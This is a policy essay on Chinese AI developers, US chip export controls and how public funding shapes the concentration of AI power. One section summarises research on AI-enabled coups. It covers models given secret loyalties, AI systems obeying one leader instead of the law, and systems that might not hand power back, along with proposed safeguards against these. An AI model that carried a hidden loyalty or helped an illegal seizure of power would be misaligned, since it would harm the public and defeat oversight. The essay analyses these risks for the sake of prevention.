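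DeepSeek has not published the terms of the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company records that list the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom alongside Tencent and other private investors in a single partnership. This arrangement suggests Liang again kept most of the control. SMIC and CXMT also invested, so two of the companies that the Big Fund built up now own part of a leading model developer.

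Chinese developers differ in how much they share. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, 2026, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index. Because Moonshot cannot recall a published model, it had to limit misuse before release. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

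Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max later that month and did not release the weights, although it had won many of its foreign users with open models. It probably expects to earn more by selling access through its cloud business. Customers who build on Qwen4-Max depend on Alibaba as OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI.

### City rivalry or private capital

Competition among cities may explain why China has so many AI developers. A mayor who wants a famous AI company has a reason to support a local start-up even if another city already has a stronger one. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes provinces competing in a similar way, through vouchers, model subsidies and schemes to attract skilled staff. City governments have also set up laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which trains researchers who later join companies.

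State support does not seem to have been decisive, however, at least for the leading developers. DeepSeek's second round raised 176 times as much as Shanghai's whole budget for computing vouchers, and nearly three-quarters of it was not state money. Stronger evidence is that DeepSeek was competing with American developers more than a year before any state fund bought its shares. RAND's *Full Stack* similarly attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to innovation at private companies, with the state helping.

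Local support may better explain the many smaller companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that public money for early-stage companies has helped inflate the market, and reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. China's shipbuilding subsidies similarly drew in many firms, few of them strong. The cities may have less to spend in future. RAND's *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* found that local budgets tightened after about 2021 and that Beijing wants to curb wasteful local incentives and rely more on investment funds, directed credit and purchase rules.

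Private and state capital are hard to separate completely. An investor may back a company because the national AI fund has done so, and a state-owned telephone company may invest for ordinary commercial reasons. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek would very probably have built large models even if every city had withdrawn its vouchers.

Chip manufacturing did not attract a similar rush of private investment, probably because a leading-edge factory can lose money for years. A new model developer, by contrast, can rent computing power as long as someone supplies the chips.

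### Export controls as an allotment of compute

The US government decides how much of that computing power Chinese companies can get. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its rules now come close to a quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it easier to license some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200. But each exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China is at most half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

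Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

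The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. One multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

So a Chinese developer can still rent about 750 H100s from a data centre without triggering the rule. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for public computers, those chips would take more than six and a half years to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's. Splitting the work among connected data centres does not avoid the rule, because it counts them as one. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

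In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to stop customers from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs Washington's permission to expand, while Microsoft can build nearby without it. This helps the five American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

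Some Asian data-centre capacity may pass directly from Chinese to American users. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) appeared beside a report that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. That is a worst-case forecast, and the companies that rent computing to Moonshot may still get licences.

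The same report describes delays at Z.AI, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Distillation had helped Chinese developers make up for scarce chips, and Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that its spread could undercut the export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are now blocking distillation themselves, so Z.AI's rivals can withhold their models' answers in addition to the chips the US government withholds.

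### The American lead and Huawei's home market

Supporters of the controls can point to these delays. Chinese companies already own little of the world's AI compute, and a developer that releases one model a year will struggle to keep up with rivals that release several. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

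Critics think the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). Huang has an interest in selling to China, but the sales figures support him. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)).

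| Supplier | Share of AI accelerators shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The concentration index for these shares is about 2,040, and including the remaining suppliers would raise it only slightly. The index was at least 9,025 when Nvidia's share was 95 percent. If Nvidia left China and the other suppliers took over its sales in proportion to their present shares, Huawei would have 42 percent and the index would hardly change.

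Other counts put Huawei further ahead. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein expected Huawei's market share to reach about 50 percent in 2026 and Nvidia's to fall to 8 percent. The Nvidia forecast looks too low given IDC's half-year figures.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different layers and different periods. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in China than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Huawei's growth replaced at most about half of the chips that Nvidia stopped supplying, and demand in China still exceeds supply. The shortage hurts Chinese developers now, while Huawei gains customers, revenue and experience that may improve its later chips. The American lead in models could be wider for a few years, but American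 chipmakers could then face a stronger rival.

US export controls only partly explain Huawei's position. China's Big Fund was set up eight years before the 2022 restrictions. Both governments have also been pushing Nvidia out of China, though for opposite reasons, and Beijing was already urging companies to buy Chinese chips when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there.

### Many developers under one party

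The Communist Party can give orders to all of China's AI model developers, so counting them does not measure how free they are. By that count, China's model layer looks about as open as America's.

Much of the state's power over AI developers is written into law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and the output must uphold "core socialist values". According to the journal American Affairs, China regulates algorithms closely but supports data centres generously, whereas in the United States physical construction faces more barriers than software does. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that the Chinese state also sets standards for evaluating models.

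Officials have used their powers against some of the largest companies. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators in public. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Also that month, a state-owned company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The national AI fund's votes at DeepSeek may be a similar arrangement.

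Most state direction is probably gentler than this. Cheng (2025) studied the state as an investor, regulator and buyer of AI, and found that local governments mainly use financial support to align companies with Beijing's aims. A developer that wants future vouchers has a reason to follow the current plan. Legal rules also limit how freely officials can share government data with AI companies. RAND counts 18 instruments through which the party-state sets priorities and disciplines both firms and local governments, which suggests that Beijing often has trouble getting officials to obey.

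Having many developers still reduces the risk that all of them back the wrong technical approach, and it lets customers switch, for example from Alibaba to Moonshot. But it also lets the government replace a developer that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Anthropic could sue, whereas Moonshot would be unlikely to win a ruling that officials had punished it for criticising them, because Chinese courts answer to the party.

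Published weights limit this control, as they do in South Korea. The party can forbid Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people abroad have already downloaded.

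## What public support means for the concentration of power

The Chinese Communist Party can give orders to about ten competing AI developers, so a market with many firms can still have one centre of power. Public support carries three dangers, and a policy that reduces one may increase another. A few firms may gain power over markets and then over politics. A government, or a faction inside it, may gain unchecked power through AI that it directs. Or officials may protect firms from competition while the firms help those officials stay in power.

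The British East India Company is an old example of such mutual protection. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) recounts that the company began in 1600 with a 15-year charter. When Parliament chartered a competitor, the company's shareholders bought enough of it to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed its monopoly. The last part of that monopoly, on tea, ended in 1833.

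### From market power to political power

Zingales calls the general pattern a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that controlled Florence. His argument has five steps:

1. Some firms have market power.
2. Market power gives them better means of influencing politics.
3. It also gives them more to gain from doing so.
4. Their influence changes what governments do.
5. Those changes protect or increase their market power.

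The evidence for rising concentration depends on how one defines the market. Zingales cites a study in which more than 75 percent of US industries became more concentrated over two decades. Akimitsu cites newer work on narrow product markets, where the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019. In AI, the case for concentration is much stronger for suppliers of chip-making machines and packaging than for model developers.

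Market power gives firms ways to influence politics besides spending money. A firm that will clearly still exist in ten years can offer a regulator the prospect of a future job without ever mentioning it. Zingales notes that JPMorgan Chase could do this at the peak of the financial crisis, but Citigroup hardly could, because nobody knew whether it would survive. The prospect also matters more to an official when few other employers need their skills. Leading AI developers may be unusually well placed to gain influence this way, since a government expert on frontier models has few comparable employers to choose from.

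Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether firms lobby more after they merge. They reasoned that competition uses up part of the profit from a favourable rule, so firms that stop competing with each other gain more from lobbying for one. Using US data from 1999 to 2017, they compared merging firms' combined lobbying before and after the merger. After the average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms usually spent. A second method, based on economy-wide merger waves, gave similar results, which makes it less likely that some common cause led firms both to merge and to lobby more. The study also found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved.

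*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) found no such pattern across whole sectors, using nearly a million lobbying records from the same years. Lobbying was no more concentrated in concentrated sectors than in others, and in some models it was less concentrated. A firm's lobbying also grew more slowly than its revenue, both among top firms and among the rest.

The two results are compatible. If lobbying rises by 0.8 percent for every 1 percent increase in revenue, a firm that doubles its revenue spends 1.74 times as much on lobbying (2^0.8). Two equal firms that merged would therefore spend 13 percent less than they had spent apart. But Cowgill and colleagues found that merged firms spent more, which suggests that weaker competition raises lobbying even though size alone raises it less than proportionally.

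There is decent evidence that lobbying works. McCarty and Shahshahani point to an extensive literature on its policy benefits, and Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to act against banks that lobbied. His evidence on Google is weaker. Employees of Google and associated entities visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015, and competition officials dropped a case against the company despite a critical staff report. The visits show that Google had access, but not that access changed the decision. Google spent only about 0.02 percent of its 2014 revenue on lobbying. Zingales thinks large firms spend so little because they have cheaper ways to get what they want. He may be right, but if both high and low spending count as signs of influence, the claim is hard to test.

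Hardly any evidence traces the full cycle between economic and political power. Katic and Mizruchi come closest, with data on 120 countries from 1988 to 2010. They found that economic concentration reduced a country's level of democracy, possibly through corporate political activity. The reverse is hard to rule out in such data, since weak democracies may also let a few firms take over the economy.

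Public support can enter the circle at the third step, because a subsidy gives its recipients something to defend. Dividing the money among competitors limits their influence when their interests conflict, as when one developer wants a rule that would hurt another. But all of them want the programme to continue. Cowgill and colleagues found that trade associations also lobby more after mergers, so firms evidently can act together when they agree. Backing five developers may therefore do little to limit their joint demands, even though it limits what each can demand alone.

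A critic writing for AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooks de facto government control of companies. The objection is only partly fair, because Zingales wants a "goldilocks" balance, in which the state can enforce the law but cannot seize what firms earn. He also describes regimes, such as Suharto's in Indonesia, that used political power to grant monopolies. But most of his remedies, such as stronger antitrust enforcement, restrain firms, and a government that directs powerful AI also needs restraints.

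### Coups with fewer helpers

Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people.

The number of people in a plot could greatly affect its chance of staying secret. If, to use an invented figure, each person independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, a plot of 500 people has a less than 1 percent chance of staying secret (0.99^500), while a plot of 20 has about an 82 percent chance.

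Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if AI systems help build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Exclusive access becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research and one developer pulls far ahead.

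The argument depends on systems that can replace most of the people a coup needs. Holding a capital city also takes physical force, which may be harder to automate than office work. The plotters would also have to trust AI systems that they could not fully check and that might not hand over power afterwards. These are reasons to expect the danger later or in a milder form, not to dismiss it. An elected leader who wants to spy on opponents or purge the civil service depends more on officials than on military force.

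An exclusive government contract probably raises the risk of concentrated power most, because one developer's model would then run in many agencies and one set of officials would control its terms of use. Buying from several developers makes a secret loyalty in any one model less useful and lets agencies check one model's work with another. It also makes one developer's refusal less effective, because the government can turn to another, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

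Public compute can reduce the danger of secret loyalties if outside researchers use it to examine models. It does less about exclusive access, because the most capable model may be one that a developer uses only internally. Grants for chip factories do not directly affect either problem, though they bring more of the chip supply under one government's legal power. A board seat gives officials inside information, which could alert them early to dangerous capabilities or tempt some of them to use those capabilities.

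### One project instead of four

At the extreme, a government could merge the leading developers into a single project. Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main Western AI and chip companies. The closest model for this partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States leads.

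The partnership would start with a pilot, buying the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If that went well, it would build a larger cluster and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield would not ban private developers from training frontier models, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Others would get those chips when the partnership moved on to the next generation. Governments would therefore be organising the foreclosure of other developers from the newest chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would mean going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

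Belfield ranks a private project, a national one and the US-led allied one on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protection against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Thorough testing before release | Allied | National | Private |
| Little pressure to race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of conflict between states | Allied | Private | National |
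| Hard for its owners to abuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Likely to happen | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, meant to start a discussion. Belfield ranks a national project last on preventing abuse, even though the paper favours centralisation, because he thinks one country's project could be used to undermine its democracy. The allied project relies heavily on the allies to prevent this.

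Security is the best argument for a single project. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop organised criminals or its own insiders from stealing a model, let alone a hostile state. Stopping a state might require intrusive vetting of staff, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. A company that adopted such rules alone would lose staff to its competitors and fall behind them. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that the government could instead provide or require the same protection at several companies. A single project might also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

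A merger would also end the race between Western developers, and that race may push them to neglect safety. Forethought expects the safety benefit to be smaller than it looks, because regulation can slow several developers at once and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Pooling all Western compute might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

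Supporters also expect a public project to answer to voters instead of shareholders. Belfield argues that allies would demand explanations before they paid, so decisions would get more scrutiny than in the Manhattan Project, which the US government hid from Congress and even the vice president. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult its allies. Those allies could leave, but the computers would be in the United States, under American guard. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or chips, though Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

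The main argument against a single project is that it would have no rival. Forethought points out that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so the people who ran it could have far better models than everyone else. It would probably also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to four. These conditions make exclusive access and secret loyalties more likely.

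One reply is that careful design could replace some of what competition does. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought answers persuasively that a developer with competitors has to sell its models to stay in business, while a single project would sell them only because of a policy that its leaders might later be able to ignore.

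Belfield also replies that rising costs will leave only a few developers anyway, which is plausible for the most advanced AI. But the difference between one project and three matters more than the difference between three and six, because with three, people can still compare projects and have somebody to complain to.

Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that centralising would be "probably net bad". Two of the three people who wrote the coups report also wrote this note, so the two documents don't independently support each other. Still, the case against centralising looks stronger, because a government can improve security at several companies but cannot easily recreate an independent rival after abolishing one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects unfinished work on another form of centralisation, a project run jointly by governments.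 One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty.

### What dispersal costs

Having more developers makes some dangers worse. The table assumes that each developer has a 5 percent chance of losing its best model to thieves and a 90 percent chance of joining an agreement to delay a dangerous kind of training. It also assumes that these chances are independent.

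| Developers at the frontier | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that all agree to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 19% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |

The same arithmetic applies to accidents, since each developer that trains a highly capable model adds another chance of one. The table probably exaggerates the effect of having more developers. Developers that follow the same security rules may all be safe or all be vulnerable, and a developer that sees its competitors join an agreement has more reason to join. But more developers surely do mean more risk, and a single holdout can undo an agreement if the others fear falling behind.

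These risks depend on what kind of dispersal the government pays for. A programme that funds developers well below the frontier adds little to the race among leading developers, but if they publish their models, it adds to the possible misuse because nobody can recall a published model. The added risk is small for a weak model and could be very large for a model that helps people make biological weapons. Contests can also create their own race. South Korea's elimination rounds gave each team a reason to put off safety work that would not earn points.

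Dispersal also has diminishing benefits. A second and a third independent developer add a great deal, because they can expose problems at the first and serve the customers it refuses. A tenth adds much less but is just as easy to steal from. If concentration of power and theft are both serious worries, a government should probably aim for a few well-guarded frontier developers, with many outsiders able to test their models.

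### Conditions on public money

Governments can attach conditions to their support, and each condition limits a particular kind of power.

Open eligibility makes it harder for officials to choose favourites and for incumbents to keep the money for themselves. It fails when anyone may apply but only large firms can qualify. CHIPS Act officials, for example, considered applicants' market share and advance orders. Publishing the reasons for each rejection would help reveal a bias towards large firms, but might not help correct it.

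Requiring the government to buy from several suppliers limits what any one of them can demand, but the suppliers may be less independent than they look if they all rent computers from the same cloud company. The requirement also strengthens the government against each supplier. A law protecting suppliers that openly refuse certain uses would offset that advantage, provided the government could still buy from others.

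Public support can limit a developer's exclusive control if it comes with duties to grant access. A developer that trains on public machines might have to sell its model to all customers on equal terms, or let independent teams test it. Equal terms can fail, as Bell's free patent licences did in telephone equipment, where newcomers had the technology but could not reach the buyers. If the testing duty covers only released models, a developer could comply fully while secretly using a far stronger one. Extending the duty to internal models would help, but the testers would then need tight security.

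Non-voting shares can give the public a return without giving officials a say in how a company runs. The government keeps its other powers, such as its option to buy more Intel shares or its ability to ban a supplier. It also still faces a conflict between regulating a developer and profiting from it.

Expiry dates are supposed to stop temporary help from making either side permanently dependent on the other. But each renewal of the East India Company's 15-year charter gave the company a reason to lobby and the Treasury a chance to ask for money. Britain's loan guarantee for ICL, meant to last at most two years, lasted nearly five. An expiry date works better if only the legislature can extend it, after a public report on what the money achieved.

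Legislative oversight limits the executive, and it is the condition most relevant to a coup. Legislators cannot oversee what they don't know about, and no US agency publishes an official list of the government's shareholdings. Secrecy makes military AI even harder to oversee. Even informed legislators may do nothing if the president's party has a majority or if the companies fund their campaigns. Information would be harder to hide from a small committee with security clearance, its own technical staff and seats for the opposition.

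Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that a government could write into its contracts. The government's AI systems should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and independent experts should check them for secret loyalties. These rules bind a president only if the president cannot quietly order a system without them, so more than one institution would have to approve changes to the most sensitive systems.

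None of this stops officials from favouring a future employer. Zingales gives the example of Robert Rubin, who as US Treasury secretary worked to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurance company. Rubin left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October. The timing does not prove a bargain, but requiring officials who award AI contracts and grants to wait before joining the companies that benefit would remove the suspicion. However, it would also discourage some AI experts from working for the government, which needs them to judge what the companies tell it.
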